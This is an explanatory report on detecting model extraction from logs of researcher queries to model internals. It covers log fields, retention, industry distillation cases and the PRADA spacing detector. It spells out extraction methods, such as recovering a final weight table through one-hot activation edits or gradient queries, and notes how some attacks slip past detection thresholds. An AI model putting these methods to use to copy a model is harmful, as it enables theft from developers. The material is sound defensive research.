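# Detecting Model Extraction in Logs of Researcher Queries to Model Internals

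## Researcher access to model internals and how a model can be copied through it

Model extraction means using a model's answers to copy its behaviour or to recover some of its weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine what it computes. Companies that spend heavily on a model usually keep the weights on their own machines and answer requests over a network, so anyone trying to copy the model without inside help has to work from its answers. Most customers receive answers as text, but some developers and research platforms also let outside researchers request numbers from inside the model, because text alone gives little idea of why a model behaves as it does.

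Those numbers are also useful to someone copying the model. The host, meaning the developer or platform that runs the model, can keep a query log, a record of who requested what, when, and what the host returned. Log monitoring means trying to identify copiers from that record, preferably while they are still copying. This is hard mainly because interpretability researchers, who study how models arrive at their answers, send the same kinds of requests as copiers.

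### One sentence through a small transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Suppose a user sends one the prompt "The truth is the". The model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words, here one token per word) and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. It then passes the four vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it, then transforms each vector further. The vector that a layer computes for a token is called an activation.

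Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses a toy model with three-number activations and an output vocabulary of three words. Its last layer computes the activation (1, 2, −1) for the final token, "the". To choose the next word, the model multiplies that activation by a final table of weights, which has one row per word. The results are the logits, the scores from which it computes probabilities.

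| Possible next word | Row of final weights | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| truth | (1, 1, 0) | 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 | about 84% |
| same | (0, 1, 1) | 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 | about 11% |
| lie | (−1, 1, 1) | −1 + 2 − 1 = 0 | about 4% |

A gradient measures how much a chosen output would change for a small change in an input, an activation or a weight. Raising the first number of the activation by 0.1 raises the logit for "truth" by 0.1. The second number has the same effect and the third has none, so the gradient of that logit with respect to the activation is (1, 1, 0), which is also the "truth" row of the weight table. A researcher who reasonably asks which parts of this activation push the model towards "truth" therefore receives three of the model's weights. This toy example shows most of the problem, although in a real model the match is exact only at this last multiplication, and a gradient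 taken further back mixes the weights of many layers.

### What researchers request, and why

An endpoint is one kind of request that a host answers. Four matter here.

| Endpoint | The toy model's answer to "The truth is the" | A typical research use |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "truth" | Testing behaviour from outside |
| Logits | 3, 1, 0 | Reading off how likely an answer is, without sampling it hundreds of times |
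| Activations | (1, 2, −1) for the last token at the last layer; one more vector for every other token and layer | Looking for an internal trace of, say, dishonesty |
| Gradients | (1, 1, 0) for the "truth" logit and that activation | Finding what an output depends on |

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access to a model by depth. Black-box access gives only text, grey-box access gives a limited view of logits and activations, and white-box access gives everything, including gradients. Outside evaluators, who test a model for dangerous abilities before its release, often get only text. They argue that sampling text cannot cover the range of possible inputs, and that methods that work on internal states can find dangerous behaviour that text testing misses. If a host refuses everyone access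 to internals to prevent copying, evaluators may therefore miss such behaviour.

In *Structured access* (2022), Shevlane proposed a middle way in which developers keep their models in the cloud and let outside researchers run interpretability analyses through a controlled interface. Query quotas would be one safeguard against model theft.

The clearest working example of researcher access to model internals is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research computing project at Northeastern University backed by the US National Science Foundation. Researchers write an experiment with its Python package, NNsight, and NDIF runs it free on models they could rarely afford to run themselves. The largest language model listed in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is Llama-3.1-405B, and NDIF deploys other models on demand.

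The prompt above comes from an NNsight demonstration in *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024). The demonstration sends "The truth is the" to the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, sets three neurons in layer 16 to 10 at the last token, and requests the output. With this edit, the model continues with "lie" instead of "truth". NNsight turns the experiment into a graph of operations. The server runs these during the model's computation and returns only the values that the code marked for saving. Besides the prompt, such a request specifies a layer, a token position, an edit and a list of results to return.

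Copying poses little risk to NDIF because it hosts models whose weights anyone can download. NDIF lists model parameters among the things NNsight users can access. A developer with secret weights would have to block access to the parameters and would still need to consider what a patient user could work out from the other internals.

### Two things a copier may want

The first kind of copy behaves like the original. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method. The copier sends many inputs *x* to the target model *M*, stores each answer *M(x)*, and trains a new model *M′* to minimize the sum of *L(M′(x), M(x))* over the stored pairs, where *L* measures how far two answers differ. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models, and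 distillation becomes extraction when the copier has no permission.

Someone may copy only one of the target's skills. *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the skill of grading other models' answers, using targets that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With roughly 300 to 2,000 queries and only the text of the targets' responses, it trained copies that reached up to 87.0% accuracy at picking the better of two answers. An active researcher could easily send 2,000 queries, so query volume alone will not reveal this kind of copying.

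The other aim is to recover actual weights. Zhao and colleagues judge that complete recovery "remains impractical for billion-parameter models", but partial recovery has already happened. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues sent targeted queries to OpenAI's public interface and recovered the final weight table of several models, up to symmetries that no outside observer could resolve. One layer is far from a working copy, but it does reveal the length of the model's activation vectors. That length gives some indication of the model's overall size, which developers often keep secret.

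Copying a model's behaviour and solving for its final weight table probably leave different traces in a log. Copying behaviour requires inputs that cover that behaviour, so the topics of the queries are informative. Solving for the table mostly requires activations that differ from one another, which almost any varied text will produce. A detector that uses only prompt topics could therefore catch behaviour copying but have no evidence of the other.

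### Why internal access may make copying cheaper

A text answer shows which words the model chose, while logits give the score of every possible word, and an activation is a long vector for a single token at a single layer. This extra information can make a model easier to copy. Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* that image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a vector for other programs to use, are easier to steal than classifiers. A high-dimensional vector carries much more information than a label, and a copier can train a new network to reproduce the vectors directly. The extra information can help even more with recovering weights. In the toy model, three prompts with suitably different activations, together with their logits, give three equations for the three unknown weights in each row, which can be solved with ordinary algebra.

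Of the model internals a researcher might query, gradients have the most direct evidence of helping someone copy a model. Someone without gradient access can estimate gradients by changing inputs slightly and observing how the outputs change, but this takes a great many queries, according to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025). An endpoint that returns gradients makes those queries unnecessary. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's outputs, reports results from Milli and colleagues. For a linear model, which multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, one gradient query reveals the whole weight vector. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, 10 gradient queries produced a copy with 95% accuracy, while copying from labels alone took 1,000 queries. For two larger image networks, gradients reduced the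 number of queries roughly tenfold, with a lower accuracy target.

These are small image models, and the saving was already smaller for networks of moderate size. It is unknown how much a gradient endpoint would save someone copying a large language model. Charnock and colleagues cite results of this kind when they write that activations and gradients make reverse engineering easier. However, a copier who wants only the model's behaviour may never use internals, because they can buy text through an ordinary commercial interface with less scrutiny than a research programme would apply.

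Charnock and colleagues expect that hosts can reduce the risk by answering requests through an interface, so that the parameters never leave the developer's servers. This stops users from copying the weights file directly, but it does much less to prevent extraction, which by definition works through the answers. To address extraction, a host needs to limit what it returns or have a way to detect what users are doing with it.

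### What a log detector does

A log detector takes a batch of logged queries, called a window, and computes a number from it. The number might describe how a user's queries are spaced, how much the batch differs from normal traffic, or how much of the space of possible activation vectors the user has reached. The detector computes the same number for reference traffic, which consists of past queries that the host believes to be honest, and sets a threshold that honest windows seldom cross. It then flags any new window that crosses the threshold. The host decides how to respond, and might review the account by hand, slow it down or ask the researcher what the experiment is for.

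Two rates describe how well this works. The detection rate is the share of copying users (or windows) that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of honest ones that it flags. Take 100 users, 10 of whom are copying the model:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Honest | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The detector flags 8 of the 10 copiers, a detection rate of 80%, and 9 of the 90 honest researchers, a false positive rate of 10%. So 9 of the 17 people it flags have done nothing wrong. One copier in ten is also a pessimistic guess for a programme that vets its researchers. If 10 users in 1,000 were copying, the same detector would flag 8 of them along with 99 honest researchers, and about 93% of the people flagged would be innocent.

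A published false-positive rate can be per window or per user, and the difference matters. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest windows, an honest researcher who fills 50 windows a year will be falsely flagged about once every two years on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

### How thin the direct evidence is

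Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes gradual extraction through an interface as a threat specific to language models. It adds that if the threat proves plausible, developers will need methods to detect attempts and limit the rate of access. Sun and colleagues (2026) write that dedicated query detectors for language models "are still limited", and most of the ideas for them come from older work on other kinds of model. For example, PRADA, which tests the spacing between one user's queries, was originally developed for image classifiers.

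The most thorough recent test on language models is by Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, and their detector reads only the text of the queries, offline. As of October 2026 there appears to be no published test of any detector on a log of activation or gradient requests, though the literature is scattered and one may exist. The closest work is by Dubiński and colleagues, who track how much of an image encoder's vector space each user's answers have covered. They use this measure to add noise to the user's answers, not to flag the user. Recent work on the logit endpoint also alters the answers. In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) defend against the attack on the final weight table by perturbing the logits, which requires no judgement about who is asking.

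A detector that works well on images or text may not work as well on activations. In the only comparable case that has been measured, Liu and colleagues moved PRADA from images to text queries without changing it, and it flagged honest users about as often as attackers. Requests for internals differ from text queries at least as much as text differs from images, because a single request may name layers, positions and edits that have no counterpart in a prompt. A new gradient endpoint also has no past traffic from which to set a threshold. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the more basic question of how each form of access changes the risk of theft as unsolved. For now, a host that wants an error rate for its activation or gradient endpoint has to measure it by staging extractions against its own model.

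## What the query log should record

A detector can only use what the host logged when a request came in. On a text service, the prompt and the answer cover nearly everything that happened. A request for internals also specifies layers and token positions and may change the model's computation partway through, so two requests with the same prompt can return completely different numbers.

### The fields

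NDIF's request format gives a good idea of what a host can record. In the NNsight demonstration with the prompt "The truth is the", the server receives the prompt, the edit to layer 16 and the value to return before it runs anything, so a host could log all three. The request has no field for the researcher's project or reasons, so the host has to collect those when it opens the account.

Here is a possible log entry for that request, assuming the researcher saves only the logits for the last token. The account, project, time and fingerprint are invented.

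| Field | Example entry | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | User 0417 | Groups one user's requests and links them to sign-up, network and payment records |
| Project | "How models represent truth" | Gives a reviewer something to compare the requests with |
| Time | 6 October 2026, 14:02:31 | Reveals bursts, and accounts that act in step |
| Model version | Llama-3.1-8B | Allows the host to rerun the request |
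| Endpoint | Logits | Some endpoints give away more than others |
| Layer | Edit at 16, output after the last | Separates a study of one layer from a sweep through all of them |
| Token positions | Last | A prompt can yield one vector or thousands |
| Shape and bytes returned | 1 × 128,256 numbers, about 257 kB | Measures how much left the server |
| Fingerprint of the input | 9f3a… | Finds repeated prompts without storing them |
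| Intervention | Three neurons in layer 16 set to 10 | Separates requests that share a prompt |

Two fields need more detail than the example shows. An NNsight experiment can read a thousand vectors on the server and return only their average, so the host should log what the experiment read as well as what it returned. For a gradient, the layer field needs to record both the output being differentiated and the input, activation or weight it is differentiated with respect to.

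The log should record every intervention, meaning any edit to the forward pass, the computation that runs from the prompt to the answer. Suppose a user sends "The truth is the" to the toy model with three-number activations but overwrites the last activation with (1, 0, 0). The logits come back as 1, 0 and −1, which are the first weights in the three rows of the final table. Overwriting it with (0, 1, 0) and then (0, 0, 1) gives the other two columns, so three requests copy the whole table. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 numbers, so the same method would take 4,096 requests if the host allowed edits immediately before the final multiplication. If the log recorded only prompts, a reviewer would see the same harmless prompt 4,096 times and none of the edits that copied the table.

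Researchers also overwrite activations for legitimate reasons. In activation patching, a standard method, they copy an activation from one run into another to find out which part of the computation an answer depends on. The log should therefore record whether each inserted value came from another run on the server or from a vector the user uploaded. Patching would not be a good explanation for a long series of uploaded vectors that each have a single non-zero entry and are inserted just before the logits.

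### Fingerprints of the input

The simplest fingerprint is a hash, a short code that a fixed formula computes from the text. The same prompt always gives the same code, so the host can count exact repeats without keeping the prompt. But changing even one letter gives an unrelated code, so a hash misses reworded prompts, and copiers do reword them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

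A similarity fingerprint can catch near-identical prompts. For example, "Explain step by step how you solved this algebra problem" and the same sentence about a geometry problem each contain nine pairs of neighbouring words. They share seven of the 11 distinct pairs, a similarity of about 64%. MinHash estimates this figure from a short list of hashes for each prompt, so the host can delete the text. But interpretability researchers also write near-identical prompts on purpose. They use minimal pairs, two inputs that differ in one detail, to find which part of a model responds to that detail, and these pairs would score just as high.

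A plain hash also does not fully hide researchers' prompts. Someone with access to the log who suspects that a rival lab is testing a particular prompt can hash that prompt and search for a match. Computing the hash with a secret key prevents this, provided that the people who read the log do not have the key.

### Storing the vectors, or something smaller

The host could also keep every answer it returns. For text this takes little space, but activations are far larger. One million tokens, with 4,096 numbers per token and 2 bytes per number, come to

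1,000,000 × 4,096 × 2 = 8,192,000,000 bytes,

or about 8.2 GB for each layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a researcher who requested all of them would receive about 262 GB. Some honest projects are much bigger. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits activations into features people can interpret, and researchers often train one on a billion tokens or more. That is 8.2 TB from a single layer.

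A large developer could afford the disks, but storing the vectors would create a new risk. They are the kind of training data that someone copying the model would otherwise have to collect request by request, and a thief who took the log would get every user's vectors at once.

The host can save storage by keeping the input tokens, the interventions and the model version instead of the vectors, then rerunning the request to recover them. At 4 bytes per token, a million tokens take 4 MB, about 1/2,000 of the space needed for one layer of their activations. The rerun takes computing time, and the host has to keep the prompts, which are probably what researchers most want to keep private.

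A host that wants to store neither prompts nor vectors can compute something smaller from each vector before deleting it.

| What the host keeps | Size for one million tokens at one layer | What it can no longer tell |
|---|---|---|
| Full vectors | 8.2 GB | Nothing is lost |
| 64 random projections of each vector | 128 MB | Whether the vectors covered 100 directions or all 4,096 |
| A 16-bit region code for each vector | 2 MB | Where in its region a vector was |
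| The number of vectors | A few bytes | Whether the vectors differed at all |

A random projection is a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, using weights that the host picks at random once and then reuses. With the weights +1, −1 and +1, the toy activation (1, 2, −1) becomes 1 − 2 − 1 = −2. A single projection is nearly useless, but 64 of them typically preserve the distance between two vectors to within about 9%, which is accurate enough to show whether a user's activations bunch together or spread out. The projections can't show whether the activations are varied enough to solve for the final weight table, because that requires vectors in all 4,096 directions and 64 projections can distinguish at most 64.

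A region code keeps only the signs of 16 projections of an activation vector, which divide the space of possible vectors into 65,536 regions. The host can use these codes to estimate coverage, the fraction of that space that a user's answers have reached. An ordinary hash of the vector would not work, because it gives nearby vectors unrelated codes. It could even give different codes to two runs of the same prompt, because rounding on parallel hardware can change the last digit of a number.

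The host can record counts and region codes for every request with little overhead. Projections are worth adding at layers where researchers request a lot of data. If the host later wants data it didn't log, it can recover it only by rerunning whatever inputs it still has.

### Signals that worked on text services

The best operational evidence on log monitoring comes from text services, where the copiers were companies with large budgets. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily produce.

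In a later case, users sent far fewer requests on average. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes attempts to extract protected reasoning, which a model writes while working out an answer and which OpenAI hides from users. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw more than 4,000 users send 16,000 requests that matched an extraction pattern, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. That is about four requests per user, so limiting each user's volume would not have helped. OpenAI then searched for related prompt patterns and found a cluster of more than 15,000 users.

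Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that OpenAI gives the user's software the hidden reasoning as an encrypted block, which the software sends back with each request. In one of their methods, the operators took a block from one conversation and asked a model in another to decrypt it. A host could look for this by logging which conversation produced each block. Logging the source of activations in the same way would help the host tell patching from the insertion of uploaded vectors.

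In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published similar advice in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which adds signals based on how much an account uses relative to what it pays. The table compares the main signals. Its last column is inference, because nobody seems to have tested these signals on researchers.

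| Signal | Reports from text services | Likely problem in a research programme |
|---|---|---|
| Network addresses and request metadata | Anthropic used them to link accounts to companies, and in DeepSeek's case to specific researchers | Honest colleagues share a university network |
| Payment | Anthropic found shared payment methods among DeepSeek's accounts | Access may be free, as it is on NDIF |
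| Timing | Anthropic saw synchronized traffic across those accounts | Forty students may run the same notebook in one class |
| Repeated prompt structure | The Tribune reports that OpenAI used prompt patterns to find related users | Minimal pairs repeat the same structure |
| Narrow targeting | Anthropic saw MiniMax concentrate on coding and tool use | Most interpretability projects study something narrow |
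| Account usage | NSA, CISA and FBI advise watching for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage | A researcher may arrive with a finished experiment |

In its investigation, Anthropic identified the company behind each campaign from network addresses, request metadata and similar indicators, and distinguished the traffic from normal use by the volume, structure and focus of the prompts. A research programme that checks its applicants already knows who most of its users are, so it mainly needs evidence from query patterns. Honest research is also more likely to resemble extraction in its query patterns than in its network data.

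Copiers also evade account-level signals. The three agencies describe third-party resellers that automatically obscure user metadata, and software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one. Anthropic found one proxy network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Networks of this size would be hard to build inside a programme that vets each applicant. A copier there would more likely use one or two accounts for a long time, so the host would see little coordination between accounts.

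Vetting can fail, so a host should still monitor accounts whose owners have university addresses. Anthropic says that copiers most commonly set up fraudulent accounts through the routes meant for educational accounts, security research programmes and startup organisations, and it has strengthened verification for all three.

Some signals concern what the user is trying to obtain. OpenAI uses machine learning and human review to look for people who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*. The model version can also be informative. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Researchers are also curious about new models, but one halfway through an experiment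 has a good reason to stay with the old one.

### How far to trust these reports

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies that did the detecting. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) describes the 16 million interactions as ones Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts". Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot AI, but gave no technical evidence and declined to share more "for security reasons". Moonshot had denied in July that it built its Kimi K3 model through distillation. The agencies' advisory supports the general claim that Chinese companies ran large campaigns, but a host cannot use it to estimate how often any particular signal is wrong.

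Anthropic has published one error rate. In October 2026 it claimed a false positive rate below 0.1% for its new safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* ties this figure to a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. The figure therefore applies to judging requests, not to deciding from a log which accounts are working together. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that Anthropic measured the rate itself, without an independent audit.

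If the 0.1% false-positive rate applied to each request, a researcher who sent 5,000 requests would have about five wrongly blocked. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, so a false positive can cost an honest user money. The rate could be much higher for interpretability researchers, because asking how a model reached its answer is part of their job.

Neither company seems to have published a detection rate or a false positive rate for account-level detection. OpenAI does report enforcement against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Nobody can calculate an error rate from these counts without knowing how many of the accounts were honest or how many copiers OpenAI missed.

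OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, reports how often automated attackers could recover reasoning from an earlier prompt. On average, 54.0% of the attacks worked against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, compared with 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. These figures are evidence that the newer model and its safeguards leak less, but they don't measure whether OpenAI can find a copier in its logs. OpenAI treats that detection as a second level of defence, based on signals from requests and accounts.

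Anthropic says that distillers now extract 90% to 99% less reasoning data than before. It is unclear how much of this drop came from detecting accounts, because during the same period Anthropic restricted how reasoning moves between accounts, added the classifier, and banned or limited persistent abusers. Anthropic can also count only the extraction that it recognises.

The agencies also recommend a measure to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers. If the host of a research platform wrongly suspected a researcher, the researcher would receive false activations and might publish conclusions based on them. A host that alters answers should log each change so that it can later tell the researcher which results to discard.

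### What the log gives away about researchers

The fields that help a host detect model copying also describe unfinished research. The example entry names a layer, three neurons and a project about truth. Anyone who read a few hundred entries like it could probably work out the researcher's hypothesis months before publication. Some readers of the log could use that hypothesis in their own work, since a large developer probably employs interpretability researchers too.

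Outside evaluators face an even greater risk, because the host may be the company whose model they are testing. Their queries would reveal which dangerous abilities they test for and how. The company could then train the model to do well on those tests without making it safer.

How long the host keeps the log determines how much a leak would expose. It also limits how far back an investigation can go.

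| Retention rule | What the host can do | What a leak would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and interventions for a year | Rerun old requests and try new detectors on them | A year of unpublished work |
| Prompts and interventions for 90 days, then fingerprints and counts | Investigate recent requests fully and follow older ones in outline | Mostly current projects |
| Fingerprints and counts only | Notice unusual patterns, then ask the researcher about them | Layers, timing and volume |

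OpenAI's case is an argument against very short retention. The earliest observed activity was on 1 July and the spikes came more than three weeks later, so a host that deleted prompts after two weeks would have lost the earliest ones by then. Slow copying would be even harder to reconstruct. Sun and colleagues trained their copies of a grading skill on at most about 2,000 queries. Spread over a year, that is fewer than six a day, and a 90-day store would hold only about 500 of them. Even so, 90 days seems a reasonable default for researchers, since the older fingerprints and counts would still show a steady pattern. Evaluators have a good case for the strictest rule, at least until they publish their results.

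Separation of duties means no single person can see everything. The detector can run on pseudonyms. Security staff then see only its scores, and another office holds the list of names. The host's interpretability researchers should have no access to any of this. But pseudonyms offer limited protection in a small field, because a specialist may recognise a group from its prompts.

An outside reviewer would address the conflict of interest more directly, but the review would be slower and the log could leak from one more place. The reviewer would also need to know enough about interpretability to recognise an ordinary experiment. A separate security team inside the host is probably adequate for most researchers, but an outside reviewer is worth the extra trouble when the user is evaluating the host's own model.

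Reviewers can start with counts, layers and times, which often reveal less than the prompts. If those don't explain the flag, a second person can approve opening only the prompts from the flagged window, and the system should record who opened them. The main drawback is delay. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic sometimes bans accounts less than two hours after a campaign begins, and a two-person review would be hard to finish that quickly. Delay matters little if a copier is collecting prompts and answers over several months. But someone reading out the final weight table with 4,096 edits might finish in an afternoon, so the host should automatically limit edits of that kind.

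Sharing information between companies makes confidentiality harder. Anthropic and OpenAI both pass indicators of distillation to other developers, and the agencies want more such sharing. Once a user is confirmed to be copying a model, a research host could share that user's network addresses and payment details. It should not share prompts, layers or interventions, because they contain researchers' ideas and the companies receiving them may compete with those researchers.

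## Testing the spacing of one user's queries

A host can look for copying by checking how much one user's queries differ. People copying a model often make new inputs by altering old ones in steps of a fixed size, which honest users have little reason to do. The PRADA detector checks for those steps by comparing a user's queries only with each other, so the host doesn't need examples of attacks or the model's training data.

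*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a spacing test designed for image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes such as the ten digits. The test doesn't judge pictures individually, because each picture sent by someone copying the model may look ordinary.

### How PRADA works

PRADA handles each new image from a user in five steps.

1. The classifier assigns the image to a class, say "3".
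2. PRADA measures the distance from this image to every earlier "3" that it has kept for the same user, and records the smallest. For images, the distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels.
3. If the smallest distance is above a threshold for that class, PRADA keeps the image for later comparisons. The kept images form the growing set.
4. Once it has recorded more than 100 distances across all classes, PRADA removes outliers, meaning any distance more than three standard deviations from the average.
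5. It computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic *W*, which measures how closely the remaining distances follow a bell curve (a normal distribution). If *W* is below a threshold δ, PRADA raises an alarm.

It repeats the test at every new query, so an alarm can also switch off again.

The growing set limits how many images the host has to store. Its threshold is the average of the distances recorded for the kept images, minus one standard deviation, and it never goes down. Suppose a user sends a first "3". PRADA keeps it, records a distance of 0 and sets the threshold to 0. The next two "3"s are at distances of 10 and 8 from their nearest neighbours. Both distances are above the threshold, so PRADA keeps both images. The recorded distances now have an average of 6 and a standard deviation of about 4.3, so the threshold rises to about 1.7. If a fourth "3" is nearly identical to the second, at a distance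 of 1, it falls below the threshold. PRADA adds the 1 to its list of distances but doesn't keep the image.

In one test, an honest user who sent 6,000 digits left 3,374 images in the growing set, taking up about 1.9 MB.

Juuti and colleagues expect the distances between honest queries to roughly follow a bell curve because the distance between two random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, almost follows a normal distribution, and pixel values are bounded. However, photographs are not random points, and PRADA records the distance to the nearest earlier image rather than to a random one. The geometry is therefore only a reason to try the test, and whether honest users produce bell curves has to be measured.

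### A worked example

The statistic is

*W* = (Σ *aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎*)² / Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²

where *x₍ᵢ₎* is the *i*-th smallest distance, *x̄* is the average and the *aᵢ* are fixed constants that depend on how many distances there are. The constants come from the positions that sorted values from a bell curve would be expected to take. *W* is close to 1 when the distances line up with those positions, and lower when they don't.

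Here are two invented sets of ten distances. PRADA would wait for more than 100, but the arithmetic is the same.

| | Sorted distances | *W* | Alarm at δ = 0.95? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped | 5, 7, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15 | 0.996 | No |
| With a spike | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 9, 11, 13 | 0.66 | Yes |

For ten values, the numerator is the square of a weighted sum of five differences: largest minus smallest, second largest minus second smallest, and so on. The weights are 0.5739, 0.3291, 0.2141, 0.1224 and 0.0399. In the bell-shaped set, the differences are 10, 6, 4, 2 and 0, so the weighted sum is about 8.81 and its square is 77.7. The denominator is the sum of the squared deviations from the average, which is 78, so the fraction is 77.7 / 78 ≈ 0.996.

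In the set with a spike, the differences are 9, 7, 5, 0 and 0. The weighted sum is about 8.54, and its square is 72.9. The squared deviations add up to 110.9, and dividing 72.9 by 110.9 gives 0.66. Neither set has a value three standard deviations from its average, so step 4 removes nothing.

Juuti and colleagues also tried two other tests of normality. They chose Shapiro-Wilk because its statistic differed most between honest and attacking queries.

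### Why synthetic queries produce spikes

The Papernot attack, named after its lead author, is the clearest case. To copy a digit classifier, the copier starts with ten real images of each digit, 100 in all, and trains a first copy on the target's answers. For each image, they use their copy's gradient to decide whether to lighten or darken each pixel, then change every pixel by the same amount, a tenth of its range. They send the altered images to the target, retrain the copy and repeat. The collection doubles every round, so after ten rounds the copier has 102,400 images, about 99.9% of them synthetic.

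A digit image in this test has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If all of them move by 0.1, the altered image lies at a distance of

√(784 × 0.1²) = 2.8

from the image it came from. This is true of every altered image, whatever digit it shows. Real distances may vary a little, for instance where a pixel is already fully black and can't get darker. Even so, when Juuti and colleagues plotted the distances from 200 attack queries, they piled up at a few values. The real images at the start supplied most of the rest.

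The Tramer attack needs no real images. It starts with random noise, then uses a line search to place new queries between existing ones, near the points where the copy's answer changes from one class to another. PRADA finds nothing unusual during the noise phase, because the distances between random noise queries closely follow a bell curve. Juuti and colleagues even included users who send random noise among their simulated honest clients. PRADA can therefore catch this attack only after the line search begins.

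### The original test on digits and road signs

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on two classifiers they had trained themselves, one for the handwritten digits in MNIST and one for the 43 classes of German road signs in GTSRB. They ran the Papernot and Tramer attacks and two of their own. T-RND alters images toward a randomly chosen class, with steps as large as a quarter of the pixel range. COLOR randomly shifts the brightness or colour of a whole image, and they ran it only on the road signs.

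They also simulated 30 honest clients, each sending 6,000 images. Five clients drew from each of six sources: the two collections, a second collection of digits, a second collection of road signs, and random noise for each classifier. They split each client's queries into 120 chunks of 50 and counted any chunk with at least one alarm as a false positive.

The last four columns give the number of queries each attack made before PRADA detected it.

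| Classifier and δ | False positives | Papernot | Tramer | T-RND | COLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.95 | 0.0% | 120 | 5,560 | 140 | Not run |
| Digits, 0.96 | 0.0% | 120 | 5,560 | 130 | Not run |
| Road signs, 0.87 | 0.0% | 430 | 5,020 | Missed | 550 |
| Road signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 430 | 5,020 | Missed | 480 |
| Road signs, 0.94 | 0.1%, leaving out sequences of one sign | 430 | 5,020 | 440 | 440 |

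On digits, PRADA caught the Papernot attack almost as early as it could. The first image of each class produces no distance, so with ten classes the earliest possible alarm comes at query 111. The Tramer attack went undetected for much longer because its first 5,000 queries were noise. Juuti and colleagues don't consider this delay a serious weakness, since the attack copies networks of this size very poorly. Even after 102,400 queries, its copy of the digit classifier scored only 6.3% for agreement with the original.

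The paper's main claim is that PRADA detects all prior extraction attacks with no false positives. The table supports this for the Papernot and Tramer attacks, but the claim doesn't cover T-RND, which was new. At δ = 0.87, the highest threshold that gave no false positives on road signs, PRADA missed T-RND completely, because T-RND's large steps happened to produce distances like those between natural images of road signs. T-RND was also more effective than the Papernot attack. With about 110,000 queries, its copy reached 47.6% agreement with the road-sign classifier, compared with 16.9% for Papernot.

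Raising δ to 0.94 catches T-RND after 440 queries but can also flag legitimate users. Juuti and colleagues simulated a self-driving car that photographs a sign repeatedly as it approaches, using 207 sequences of 30 pictures each. Pictures within a sequence were close together and pictures from different sequences were far apart, so the distances didn't form a bell curve. At 0.94 this traffic set off many false alarms, which the 0.1% in the table doesn't include. For a service used by such cars, none of the three thresholds both caught T-RND and avoided frequent false alarms. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting.

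The car is the most realistic client in the test. The other honest clients drew pictures at random from a collection, but real users tend to send related queries one after another. Interpretability researchers do this deliberately when they send minimal pairs.

The false positive rates are also per chunk, and the paper doesn't report how many clients had at least one false alarm. A host can't work that out from the per-chunk rate, because one new query barely changes the list of distances, so alarms probably come in runs.

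### How much the copier has by the time of the alarm

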